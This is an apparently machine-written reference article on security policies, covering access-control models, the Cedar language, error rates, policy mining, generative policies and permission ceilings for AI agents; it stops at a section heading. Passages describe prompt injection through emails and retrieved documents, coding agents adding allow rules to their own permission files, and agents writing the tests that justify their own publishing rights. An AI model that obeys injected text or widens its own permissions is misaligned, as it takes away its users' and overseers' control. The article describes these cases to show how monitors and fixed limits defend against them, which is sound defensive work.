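# Security policies that systems learn from people and then write for themselves

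## Security policies and how systems apply them

A security policy is a set of rules that determines which requests a computer system permits or denies. When a nurse opens a patient's record, or a program writes a file to a shared folder, the system first checks the request against the policy. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when many people kept their files on one shared mainframe and not everyone was supposed to read every file. *Policy-Based Management*, a history of the field by Boutaba and Aib, describes the access-control matrix that the computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced in 1969. The matrix is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each protected object. Each cell lists what that user or program may do to that object, such as read it or write to it.

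For most of the time since then, people have filled in that table themselves or written rules in its place. Since the 2000s, researchers have also built algorithms that infer rules from people's earlier decisions, and some recent systems write rules for their own operation. All of these policies have the same basic parts.

### A policy as a function

An access request has a subject (who is asking), an action (what they want to do), a resource (what they want to do it to) and a context (the circumstances, such as the time of day). The OpenID Foundation (2025), in a draft standard for exchanging such requests between programs, defines a request as exactly these four items, with the context optional. A security policy is then a function

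f : S × A × R × C → {permit, deny}

where S, A, R and C are the sets of possible subjects, actions, resources and contexts. Every possible request gets one of two answers, and that includes requests nobody had in mind when they wrote the rules. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics*, describe a policy as essentially a "classifier" that labels each request as allowed or denied. Machine-learning algorithms produce classifiers from examples, which is why a policy is something an algorithm can learn at all.

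Administrators rarely list the function's values one by one. They write rules, each of which covers many requests. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a guide for US federal agencies, give a hospital example. In ordinary words the rule is: a nurse practitioner in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A machine needs something stricter. Here is the same rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language in use at Amazon Web Services:

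```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"View",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.jobTitle == "Nurse Practitioner" &&
  principal.department == "Cardiology" &&
  resource.category == "Heart patient record"
};
```

In Cedar, "principal" means the subject and "&&" means "and". A rule has up to three parts (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The effect (permit or forbid) comes first, followed by the scope, which names the subjects, actions and resources the rule concerns, and then any further conditions. A fourth condition here could test the context, such as the hour of the request or the network address it comes from.

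### Roles, attributes and defaults

The hospital rule is an example of attribute-based access control because it tests attributes, which are recorded properties of the subject and the resource. Role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn introduced in 1992, is older and still very common. An administrator defines a role such as "manager" or "analyst", attaches permissions to it, and assigns people to it. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes that person's role assignment without editing any permissions.

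Roles become awkward when an access decision depends on several properties. Suppose a hospital wants access to depend on job title (10 values), department (8), site (3) and whether the person has finished privacy training (2). A separate role for every combination makes 10 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 480 roles, many with only a few members. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion", the usual term. An attribute-based rule instead tests the four properties directly. Hu and colleagues also point out that a role is itself an attribute, so role-based rules are in some ways a special case of attribute-based ones.

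Attribute-based rules are also convenient because a newly hired nurse practitioner gets access as soon as someone records her title and department, without anyone editing a rule. But the policy then works correctly only if those records are accurate. If a nurse changes departments and nobody updates her record, she keeps her old access.

In most designs, the system refuses any request that no rule mentions, a convention known as default deny. Under this convention, if an administrator forgets a rule that grants access, a legitimate user is blocked and reports the problem. In a system that allows access unless a rule removes it, a forgotten rule lets everybody in, and the gap may stay open for years. Cedar denies by default, and any forbid rule overrides every permit rule. Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with a to-do-list application in which one rule lets any user create a list and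 another forbids interns to do so. An intern who tries to create a list matches both rules, so Cedar refuses the request.

Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, argues that treating refusal as the safe outcome may no longer be enough for cars, planes and internet-connected devices. This objection to default deny is fair for anything that moves, since a driver locked out of the brakes could crash. Default deny works better for records and files, where refusal usually causes a delay.

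Under the principle of least privilege, the rules should grant a subject only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in, though it doesn't prevent either. An intruder who steals a billing clerk's password can do whatever the clerk can do, so the clerk should not have permission to delete clinical records.

### Deciding and enforcing

Many programmers write access checks straight into an application's code. Cutler and colleagues point out that the nested conditions are easy to get wrong, that an auditor has to read the program to find out who can do what, and that changing the policy means changing the software. The alternative is to keep the policy outside the application. One component, the decision point, evaluates the policy. Another, the enforcement point, intercepts requests for the resource and carries out the decision.

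When the nurse's software asks for a record, the enforcement point intercepts the request and passes its details to the decision point. The decision point looks up the relevant attributes, evaluates the rules and returns an answer. The enforcement point then releases the record or blocks the request. The two components can come from different suppliers. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), the final version of the OpenID standard, specifies a common format so that neither component depends on the other's inner workings.

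Real decision points sometimes return more than two answers. XACML, a policy language that became a standard in 2003, also has "Indeterminate" and "Not Applicable", roughly for cases where the evaluation failed or no rule matched. Someone must decide how the enforcement point handles these answers. Under default deny, it refuses the request in both cases, so every request is still either allowed or refused.

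An access check doesn't protect data if people can get around it. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes a 2022 case in which a government website leaked confidential gun-permit data. Administrators had restricted access to a workbook in Tableau, a program for displaying data, but not to the sheets inside it, so the public could reach the underlying dataset through the sheets.

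### Wrong permits and wrong denials

A policy can fail by allowing a request that the people responsible would have refused (a wrong permit) or by refusing one that they would have allowed (a wrong denial). Suppose a hospital's whole policy is the cardiology rule above plus default deny, and ten requests arrive.

| | Request | Policy | People responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiology nurse practitioner views the record of a heart patient in her care | permit | permit | correct |
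| 2 | Cardiology nurse practitioner views a heart patient's record before discharging him | permit | permit | correct |
| 3 | Cardiology nurse practitioner on night cover views the record of a heart patient on the ward | permit | permit | correct |
| 4 | Cardiology nurse practitioner views the heart record of a neighbour she does not treat | permit | deny | wrong permit |
| 5 | Nurse practitioner who left cardiology last month, but whose entry still lists that department, views a heart patient's record | permit | deny | wrong permit |
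| 6 | Emergency physician views the record of an unconscious heart patient | deny | permit | wrong denial |
| 7 | Billing clerk views a heart patient's clinical notes | deny | deny | correct |
| 8 | Oncology nurse practitioner views the record of a heart patient she does not treat | deny | deny | correct |
| 9 | Cardiology nurse practitioner deletes a heart patient's record | deny | deny | correct |
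| 10 | Outside contractor views a heart patient's record | deny | deny | correct |

The people responsible would have refused six of these requests (4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), but the system allowed two of them, so the wrong-permit rate is 2/6, or about 33%. They would have allowed the other four (1, 2, 3 and 6), but the system blocked one, so the wrong-denial rate is 1/4, or 25%.

Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure, here seven correct decisions out of ten, hides which kind of error a policy makes. Suppose the emergency physician complains and an administrator adds a rule that any hospital employee may view heart patients' records. Wrong denials fall to 0/4, but the billing clerk and the oncology nurse now get in too, so wrong permits rise to 4/6, or 67%, and accuracy is 60%. A policy that refuses every request also has an accuracy of 60% on this table, with no wrong permits and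 four wrong denials out of four. The two policies have the same accuracy, although the first exposes records to employees who should not see them and the second blocks even the staff who need them to treat patients.

The column for the people responsible is also the hard one to fill in. The people who decide who should have access often don't type in the rules themselves, and two managers may disagree about request 8. In most working systems, that column exists only for the few requests that somebody has looked into.

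### Why only one kind of error gets reported

The emergency physician in the table will call within minutes, but nobody will call about the neighbour's record, because the nurse got what she wanted and the neighbour doesn't know. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes the same pattern among real users, who contact administrators when the system denies a request but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions. A wrong permit looks exactly like a correct one in the system's log. Xiang and colleagues observe that it also causes no crash or slowdown that might draw attention, and they cite an estimate that US companies took 206 days on average to detect a data breach.

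Administrators spend their effort fixing requests that were wrongly denied, often under time pressure, and the quickest fix is to grant too much access. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study of how administrators resolved real access-denied problems. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix introduced a security misconfiguration. In one online forum thread about a blocked web page, the answer with the most votes was to turn off the web server's access control entirely.

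Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 20 participants worked on five real access-denied problems. Without help, 44.0% of the fixes were insecure. With a tool that showed alternative changes and how each would affect the rest of the system, 2.0% were. The sample was small and nine of the participants were graduate students, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, a drop that large suggests that much of the over-granting happens because people don't see what else a change allows, and less of it because they are careless.

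### AI agents as subjects

The subject of a request can be an AI agent, which is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as file access, email or a command line. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments (for example "send email", with a recipient and a message). Ordinary software around the model executes the call. A tool call is therefore an access request, and the software that executes it is a natural place for an enforcement point. Hu and colleagues allowed for non-human subjects in 2014, but assumed that a person or organisation with the proper authority stands behind each operation. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in content an agent reads in order to redirect what it does, violates that assumption. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains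 an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The model may follow that instruction as if the user had typed it. If the policy lets the agent send email on the user's behalf, the invoices go out. This is a wrong permit even though the agent had permission to send email.

"Policy" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward, where it is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in a given situation. An agent may have both kinds of policy, with the reinforcement-learning policy determining which tool call it attempts and the security policy determining whether the attempt succeeds. Here, "policy" alone always means a security policy.

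### Why hand-written policies decay

A policy that is right when written can be wrong a month later. Xiang and colleagues list four kinds of change that force an update: people join, leave or switch roles; data becomes sensitive; the system gains new features; and organisations move data from one domain to another. In *Baaz*, Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg likewise attribute frequent permission updates, and the inconsistencies that follow, partly to high turnover in organisational roles. Updates that add access tend to happen because somebody is waiting for them. Nobody is waiting for access to be removed, so users gradually accumulate permissions from jobs they no longer do.

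Access policies are harder to manage in large organisations. An organisation with 2,000 employees, 10,000 resources and four possible actions has 80 million subject-action-resource combinations, even before context is considered. One rule can cover many combinations, but *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Jimenez, 2019) describes large organisations that maintain thousands of permissions for thousands of users by hand. The rules are also seldom all in one place. A single website may check access in its web server, application code and database, each with its own format and sometimes its own team.

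Simplifying even two rules can introduce an error. In the to-do-list application, Cutler and colleagues replace the rule for all users and the exception for interns with a single rule that looks equivalent. An automated comparison of the old and new policies finds a request on which they differ, because interns can no longer see the lists they already own. A careful reader might have caught that mistake among a handful of rules, but not among several thousand written over a decade by people who have since left. Nobody can keep a policy of that size correct just by reading it, so administrators have a strong reason to hand some of the work to an algorithm.

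## What it means for a system to set its own policy

An administrator can give an algorithm a little of the policy work or nearly all of it. One hospital might let a program suggest rules, which an administrator accepts or rejects every Friday. Another might let the program put new rules into force overnight. Both hospitals could say that their system sets its own policy, but only at the second could a new rule give someone access to a patient's record before anyone has read the rule.

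### Who supplies each part

These arrangements differ in who supplies the examples, who supplies the rules, who sets the limits on the rules, and who has the authority to change those limits.

A learned policy is a set of rules that an algorithm infers from examples, such as managers' past decisions, a written handbook or a log of what employees did. A self-generated policy is one that a system produces for its own operation, without a person writing the rules. A policy is often both, but software may infer rules that an administrator then checks and types in by hand, and a device may generate its own policy by filling in a template, without learning anything.

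The limits restrict what any rule can do. Write P for the set of requests that the current rules permit, and B for the largest set that people are willing to let any rules permit. The limit is then

P ⊆ B

which means that every permitted request must lie inside B. A hospital might decide that no rule, whoever or whatever wrote it, may let a contractor delete clinical records. In Cedar, an administrator can write this as a forbid rule, which then holds whatever permit rules an algorithm adds. Limits can also guarantee access, for example by requiring every version of the policy to let emergency physicians open an unconscious patient's record. Fixed limits are constraints that people set and that no learned or self-generated policy may override.

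Somebody also has the authority to replace B with a different set. If the system itself can do that, B is only a starting point.

The answers give four degrees of self-determination. The ordering is this reference's own and not an established scale.

| Degree | Who writes the rules | Who puts them into force | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies human rules | people | people | people |
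| Proposes rules | the system | people | people |
| Adopts rules within fixed limits | the system | the system | people |
| Revises the limits | the system | the system | the system |

In successive rows of the table, people stop writing rules, then stop approving them, and finally lose control of the limits. The source of a system's examples doesn't determine its row, because a program that learns from managers' decisions might only propose rules, or might adopt rules that nobody has read.

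One system can also belong in two rows if it adopts some policy changes and only proposes others. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites Progent, a permission system for AI agents that narrows its policy silently but needs approval to expand it. A narrowing allows nothing new, while an expansion allows at least one request that the policy refused before.

### Three test cases

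A spam filter has a policy about which messages reach an inbox. Users mark messages as junk, and the filter adjusts its rules from these examples without asking anyone to approve the change. The email provider sets the limits, which typically let the filter move a message to the junk folder but not send replies. A spam filter therefore adopts rules within fixed limits, which puts it further down the table than many people would guess. The table orders systems by who decides and leaves out how much harm a bad decision can do. When a spam filter wrongly blocks a message, the user usually just has to look through the junk folder.

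A firewall controls which network connections a computer may make or accept. The security company ESET sells one with a learning mode, which its *Learning mode settings* describes. In this mode, the firewall automatically saves a rule for each connection it observes. An administrator decides beforehand which details go into a rule (the application, the port, the remote address) and can cap the number of rules per application. If a rule records only the application's name, a single connection from an email program to a company's mail server can lead the firewall to let that program connect to other addresses too.

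The firewall blocks nothing while it learns, so its examples contain no refusals. If malicious software is already sending data out of the computer, the firewall writes rules allowing those connections too. ESET warns that the computer is not fully protected in this mode and recommends it only for initial set-up. When the learning period ends, the software prompts the user to switch to another mode, and ESET's *End learning mode* recommends reviewing the rules. If an administrator reviews the list and removes the entries that look wrong, the firewall has only proposed rules, but if the administrator clicks through without reviewing them, the same software has adopted its own rules.

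The third case is an agent that can edit its own permission file. Claude Code, a coding agent, normally asks before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the approval as an allow rule in a local settings file. In a git repository (a project folder with a recorded history of changes), the rule usually covers the whole repository. Up to this point, the software only proposes the rule and a person approves it. Anthropic also notes that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in a prompt cannot change what the program allows.

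However, a coding agent that could edit its permission file unchecked could add an allow rule for itself. If people kept their prohibitions in the same file, the agent could also delete those, and so revise its own limits. Claude Code treats the folder that contains the settings as a protected path, and each operating mode has its own rule for writing there. One mode, bypassPermissions, skips the permission prompts even for protected paths. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, rules that deny an action still block it in that mode, while rules that allow one have no effect. An allow rule that an agent added in that mode would therefore make no difference until the user switched to a stricter one. Where Claude Code belongs in the table depends on its mode, which a user can change in seconds.

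### From policy evolution to generative policies

The idea of a policy that changes itself is older than AI agents. In *Policy Evolution* (2004), a research proposal from Pennsylvania State University, Patrick McDaniel called existing security policy "inert" because it changed only when an administrator edited it by hand. He wanted the system to detect when a change was needed and work out what to change. The proposal was part of autonomic computing, an effort at the time to build computers that configure, repair and protect themselves.

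McDaniel divided the work into three steps. In introspection, the system collects data, such as the requests people make, the rights they hold and the rights they use. In synthesis, it uses machine learning or statistics to extract facts from these data. It might find, for example, that nobody in a department has opened a certain folder all year. In reconstruction, it uses those facts to change the policy.

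McDaniel's main example was a "use it or lose it" rule, which removes rights that their holders never use. If a pharmacist has 12 permissions and uses only nine of them over six months, the system removes the other three. After enough rounds, users keep only the permissions they use, which McDaniel described as a usage-based form of least privilege. Because the rule only removes permissions, it cannot create a wrong permit. It can create wrong denials, because one of the three removed permissions may have been for an emergency that didn't happen in those six months. McDaniel suggested exempting some rights, such as administrator access.

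McDaniel also mentioned systems that would reduce maintenance by anticipating future needs. These would have to grant rights that nobody had yet asked for, so they would need expansions, which could introduce wrong permits. As a cautious start, he proposed that the system only suggest new policies to administrators. He left the problem of moving from one policy to the next without opening a gap during the change outside the initial project, though he called it enormously important. For instance, a user may have a file open when the system removes the right to read it.

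Thirteen years later, a group of researchers from IBM, Purdue University and the American and British defence research laboratories proposed going further. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Policy model for Autonomic Management*, objected that existing methods require a manager to predict future conditions and define the rules in advance. Bertino, Calo and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Policy Architecture for Access Control Use Case*, wrote that under the current model the managed system "has no ability to define its own policies". They demonstrated an alternative in a simulated military surveillance mission, in which devices from several allied countries generate their own access rules.

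People still start the process by giving high-level guidance. In *The Generative Policy Approach for Dynamic Collaboration in Coalition Environments* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2018), devices create access-control policies from this guidance, with no further human involvement as the system's configuration changes. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, specifies that the guidance usually has two parts. The first describes the context, meaning the types of device that a given device can expect to meet and the attributes of each type. The second is a policy generator, which may be a template or an answer set grammar (a formal description of which rules are valid). When the device detects that another device has joined, left or taken on a new role, it uses the generator to find the policies that fit the new situation.

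*Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (Cunnington, White and de Mel, 2019) describes an American autonomous vehicle that moves to another part of a city, where its camera can now see pedestrians. The vehicle generates a local policy that lets it answer requests for information about them, and shares the policy so that other American devices can send the vehicle these requests. A country in the coalition can also constrain all its devices, for example by forbidding them to share the face-recognition model with a partner whose trust score is below a threshold. If people set that threshold and the devices cannot change it, the vehicle adopts rules within fixed limits.

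Calo, Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Generation of Access Control Policies*, made the same argument for protected resources in general. They observed that an administrator must revoke access by hand even where a system has a mechanism for doing so. They wanted resources to generate and manage their own policies according to the context of use. Unlike McDaniel's example, which only took rights away, these resources would also grant them, without anyone reviewing each grant.

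Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Generative Policies on Security Metrics*, say the effect of generated policies on a system's overall security is unclear, and offer a simple model for determining when such policies improve it. They also show that, for some types of security metric, a system with generated policies is equivalent to one with manual policies, and that the metrics of each map onto those of the other. An organisation can therefore use those metrics to compare both kinds of policy on one scale.

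### The case for delegation and its main objections

The argument for letting systems make policy rests on four premises:

1. People cannot write enough rules fast enough.
2. People's decisions and texts carry enough information for an algorithm to learn from.
3. Fixed limits hold.
4. Human review catches the mistakes that remain.

The generative-policy papers give the most support to the claim about speed. Cunnington and colleagues write that no human operator could produce all the policies for all devices in all contexts in time. Verma and colleagues (2018) add that experts who can define such policies are hard to find near a battlefield. Calo, Bertino and colleagues (2017), in *Research Challenges in Dynamic Policy-Based Autonomous Security*, point to the growing number of smart devices per person. To test policy-generating systems, Cunnington and colleagues built an artificial data set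 with six environmental conditions, such as wind speed and visibility, at five levels each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Four kinds of terrain and two kinds of mission bring the total to 125,000 situations.

One objection is that advocates count the situations a policy must cover when they should count the rules people would have to write. The same paper contains a sample rule for deciding whether one partner may borrow another's device. It requires sufficient trust, an available device, a low risk that an enemy has compromised it, urban or mountainous terrain, and moderate wind. Those five conditions settle requests in all 125,000 situations, and a person can write them down in a few minutes. An advocate can answer that the hard part is finding the right five conditions and noticing when they no longer fit.

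*Policy by Example* (2017) offers a small piece of direct evidence for the premise about information. Eight expert users labelled 1,230 example situations with their decisions about their data. An algorithm then predicted their decisions in new situations more accurately than a baseline and a naive method did. The paper presents this as a test of feasibility and makes no claim about general usability.

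The objection is that the examples or texts may not contain the answer. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) reports on an experiment in which a language model wrote permission policies for Amazon's cloud from descriptions. The policies tended to be too permissive, largely because the descriptions were imprecise or incomplete. Many were also incomparable with the correct policy, meaning that each allowed something the other refused. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes systems that turn ordinary language into formal rules, because they typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the output, so nothing guarantees that the policy is correct. An algorithm that must return a rule for every request has to guess when the examples or texts lack the answer, and the finished rule doesn't show which parts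 were guesses and which came from a person.

The premise about fixed limits has a mathematical argument behind it. Zhang and Zhang consider an AI agent that changes while it works, by storing memories or acquiring tools. When a user grants it permission to act, the grant fixes a ceiling B. Whatever set of permissions the software later proposes, a separate monitor cuts it down to

P_new = P_proposed ∩ B

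so that only the part inside the ceiling takes effect. If the ceiling contains "view" and "annotate", and the proposal is "view" and "delete", the agent gets "view". Zhang and Zhang then prove that every protected effect stays within a ceiling that a user issued. The proof is a chain of inclusions: what an action really does lies within what it requested, the request lies within the current permissions, and those lie within B.

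The objection is to the assumptions, which require that every protected action pass through the monitor, that the request describe everything the action will do, and that the agent be unable to alter the monitor. An agent that hands work to another agent must also pass on no more than its own ceiling allows. The leak of gun-permit data through an unprotected sheet shows how easily a real system breaks the first of these conditions. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model without measurements, and they acknowledge that choosing B is difficult, since a high ceiling protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. The generative-policy researchers Calo, Verma and colleagues (2018) were also concerned with limits, and their paper *How to prevent Skynet from forming* discusses mechanisms to keep military devices that determine their own policies from becoming malignant.

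Review is supposed to catch whatever passes the limits. A person who reads a proposed rule may know things that no log contains, such as that a department closes next month. But people sometimes approve requests they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day in which an AI agent sometimes attempted actions that went too far. When a prompt showed them such an action, they approved it 40%, 46% or 67% of the time, depending on their permission system. The 67% comes from participants who had first set up four rules of their own. It covers only the actions that their rules sent to a prompt, so it doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient. A defender of review can argue that the prompts still stopped between a third and three-fifths of these actions, and that automatic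 checks on expansions could leave people fewer requests to judge.

The importance of each premise depends on how much the system decides for itself. If it only proposes rules, the argument depends almost entirely on review. If it also adopts them, the fixed limits matter most, because a bad rule can do damage before anyone reads it. If it can revise its own limits, the premise that they are fixed is false, so that arrangement needs a separate defence.

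### Information and authority

All these systems use information to decide what to permit, but information that an action would be useful, or even safe, does not by itself authorize it. Suppose a hospital's logs show that billing clerks finish claims faster when they can read clinical notes. That is a reason to consider giving them access, but the decision still belongs to whoever is responsible for patients' records, even if an algorithm found the pattern.

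Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with an agent that is allowed to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a document the agent retrieves contains a request to copy Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task. The directory entry settles who the contact is, which the user's permission left open. Copying Bob would add a recipient the user never approved, so it needs approval from someone entitled to give it. If the agent treats the document's request as permission, the result is a prompt injection, or an honest mistake with the same effect.

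Restricting the form of the information does not solve this problem. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks some source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Even a one-word answer can cause confidential data to leave the organisation, so the software still has to check whether the source is entitled to approve a release. People can grant such a right in advance, for example by letting an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions.

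Relying on an agent's good record raises the same difficulty. Many organisations give an AI agent more freedom after it performs well, much as they would a new employee. Zhang and Zhang accept this below a fixed ceiling, because the user has already consented to everything under it. They object to letting good performance raise the ceiling. Competence at a task doesn't show that an agent can resist prompt injection, and the evidence often comes from the same session in which the agent would gain the extra freedom. For example, a coding agent that reports that all tests pass and asks for permission to publish the software may have written those tests. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the only security guarantee left is B. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent cannot produce, such as an independent evaluator's verdict or a fresh signature from a person.

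Authority can also lapse when the agent or its task changes. A user who lets an agent diagnose a failed test has approved that agent, with its current tools, for that job. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach to each grant a list of the changes that leave it valid. If the agent starts using an unlisted tool, or moves from testing code to releasing it, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action lies inside the ceiling. They also require any change to the monitor, the approval rules or the logs to come from an authority outside the agent's own ceiling. An agent may suggest an edit to its permission file, but someone who holds that outside authority has to make it.

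## Inferring rules from past human decisions

An administrator may decide access requests for years without ever writing down a reason. *Policy Evolution with Genetic Programming* (Lim, Cheng et al., 2007) observes that people find it easier to decide a particular case than to explain the principle behind it. Policy mining tries to recover the missing rules from past decisions. The algorithm takes a log of past requests and their answers, and produces a policy that mostly gives the same answers and also decides new requests.

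### The learning problem

Write the log as n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an access request and yᵢ is the decision, either permit or deny. For a candidate policy f, let WP(f) be the number of logged requests that people refused and f permits, and WD(f) the number that people allowed and f refuses. K(f) measures how complicated the rules are, for example by their total number of conditions. The task is to find the policy that minimises

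L(f) = α · WP(f) + β · WD(f) + γ · K(f)

where someone chooses the weights α, β and γ before the algorithm runs. Without the last term, a policy that simply lists every permitted request in the log would get a perfect score, although it would refuse everything new.

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) states a stricter version, in which the policy must permit exactly the known authorisations and use as few rules as possible. This is equivalent to making α and β so large that a single error outweighs any reduction in the number of rules. The strict problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Practical miners therefore produce a good policy that may not be the best one.

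The weights can change which policy the algorithm returns. Suppose policy A makes 2 wrong permits and 30 wrong denials on a log, policy B makes 10 and 5, and both are equally complex. If wrong permits and wrong denials have equal we
ights (α = β = 1), A has a weighted error of 32 and B has 15, so the algorithm picks B. If wrong permits weigh ten times as much (α = 10, β = 1), A has 50 and B has 105, so it picks A. The algorithm switches to A once a wrong permit counts for more than 25/8, or about three, wrong denials. The log doesn't show what this ratio should be, because that depends on what an intruder could do with the data and how much harm it does to block an employee. A hospital and a public library should therefore set it differently even if their logs looked the same.

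The weight on complexity, γ, also affects security. Removing a condition shortens a rule but lets it permit more, so a high γ tends to produce simpler rules that grant extra permissions.

The log also contains no decision for most possible requests. In the earlier example of an organisation with 80 million possible combinations, a log might cover one million. WP and WD would not measure what a policy does with the other 79 million. Coverage can be low in practice. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amazon data set with more than 36,000 users, in which fewer than 10% had requested any given permission.

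Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, argue that a policy mined from logs should be allowed to include "over-assignments", which are permissions that don't appear in the log. They compare mining a policy from logs to learning from positive examples only. If an algorithm treated every unlogged request as refused, an employee who opened 40 of a project's 50 files last year would lose access to the other ten. Some over-assignments will be correct and others will grant access wrongly, and the log alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

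Many log entries record what an old policy allowed automatically rather than what a person decided. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) treats logs as the policy an organisation actually follows, including undocumented manual changes and old settings. If one of those settings was a mistake, the log still records the access it allowed as approved.

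### Twenty database administrators

In *Generative Policies for Coalition Systems*, Bertino, Russo and colleagues warn about cases where many people in an organisation hold the database-administrator role but the examples show only a few of them with a certain permission. Suppose there are 20 administrators, and the log shows that managers granted three of them permission p, which lets them restore the payroll database from a backup. The log contains nothing about p for the other 17. Five of the 20, including all three with the permission, belong to the payroll team.

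| Rule for permission p | Conditions | People permitted | Unobserved grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the database-administrator role | 1 | 20 | 17 |
| Three named people | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Database administrators on the payroll team | 2 | 5 | 2 |

All three rules agree with every entry in the log, so WP and WD are zero for each, and the rules' scores differ only in complexity. Their complexity terms are γ, 3γ and 2γ, so the algorithm chooses the rule for the whole role, which includes 17 grants that don't appear in the log. A rule with no conditions, which lets anyone restore the payroll database, would score even better. Lim and colleagues saw this happen in practice when they trained their system only on permitted requests and it learned to permit everything.

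A single refusal can change the result. If the log also shows that a manager turned down a database administrator from another team, the rule for the whole role wrongly permits one request, and its penalty becomes α + γ. The payroll rule's penalty is still 2γ, which is lower whenever α is greater than γ.

A grant that doesn't appear in the log may still be correct. If every database administrator on the payroll team needs p, the payroll rule is correct, the list of names wrongly denies p to two people, and the rule for the whole role creates 15 wrong permits. But managers may have approved those three people because they had passed a background check that the log doesn't record. In that case, the list is correct for now, and the payroll rule grants p to two people who may not have passed.

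The list of names overfits, meaning it matches the examples so closely that it fails on new cases. If one of the three people leaves and a replacement takes over the same work, the replacement is locked out. The rule for the whole role generalises unsafely, because it extends a permission to people the examples give little reason to trust with it. The payroll rule could rest on a coincidence, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose the company also records 30 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of ten of the 20 administrators. The chance that a given fact is true of all three people is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 10.5%. On average, about three of the 30 facts would fit the examples by luck, and an algorithm could build a rule on any of them.

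Bertino and colleagues suggest counting how many holders of a role have the permission before granting it to the role. Here 3 of the 20 holders (15%) have it, which is a weak basis for granting it to everyone in the role. They also propose adding background knowledge, such as the organisation's hierarchy of roles, and requiring each rule to specify whom or what it covers.

In one case study, a symbolic learner (a program that searches for logical rules) recovered some of the original policies from a public set of requests and decisions in the policy language XACML, but it also learned three faulty rules. One depended on the age of the subject and resource, another barely specified the subject, and the third treated XACML's "Not Applicable" as a real decision. Filtering out "Not Applicable" responses beforehand would have prevented only the third error.

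### Genetic programming

Genetic programming searches for a rule by trial and selection, in imitation of natural evolution. In their first experiment, Lim and colleagues, from IBM and the University of York, used these steps:

1. Generate 1,024 random rules. Each is a tree whose leaves are facts about a request, such as the reader's clearance, and whose branches combine them with operators such as "greater than" and AND.
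2. Score each rule by the number of example decisions it matches.
3. Select rules to breed, with better odds for those that score well.
4. Swap random branches between pairs of rules, and sometimes replace part of a rule with something new.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a rule is good enough or after 50 generations.

The target was part of the Bell-LaPadula policy, a classic model for protecting military secrets. A person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity level and covers all its subject categories. With five levels, five categories and 100 random examples, all ten runs found a rule equivalent to the target.

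With ten categories, the system learned a weaker rule that checked the categories and ignored the levels. Under that rule, someone with the lowest clearance could read the most sensitive document in their categories. Lim and colleagues attribute this to cases missing from the sample. Two random sets drawn from n categories are identical with probability 1/2ⁿ, so 100 examples contain about three identical pairs when n = 5 but usually none when n = 10. Adding the missing cases by hand let the system learn the full rule. In another test, nine examples were enough because they covered every combination of the relevant comparisons. This suggests that the variety of examples in a training log can matter more than their number.

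Wrong examples did less damage than missing ones. When up to 30% of the examples had the wrong decision, the learned rules stayed similar because the correct examples were still in the majority. This protection depends on the mistakes being scattered. If an administrator always makes the same mistake with the same kind of request, the wrong examples of that request will outnumber the correct ones.

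The second experiment replaced yes-or-no decisions with ten bands of risk. At first, the system could learn only the lowest band, because for each of the others a rule that always answered "not in this band" already matched between 92 and 97 of the 100 examples. Lim and colleagues then weighted the score so that a rule lost 3 points for putting a request three bands too low and 1.5 for putting it three bands too high. This is another form of the choice between α and β, and they made it explicitly for security reasons.

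The weighted rules put 88.2% of the 100 original combinations of levels in the right band, but 50.1% of 100 new combinations with fractional levels, although the new combinations resembled the original ones. A redesign that learned how far each request lay from every band put 82.0% of the original set and 61.0% of the new set in the right band.

### Mining attribute-based rules

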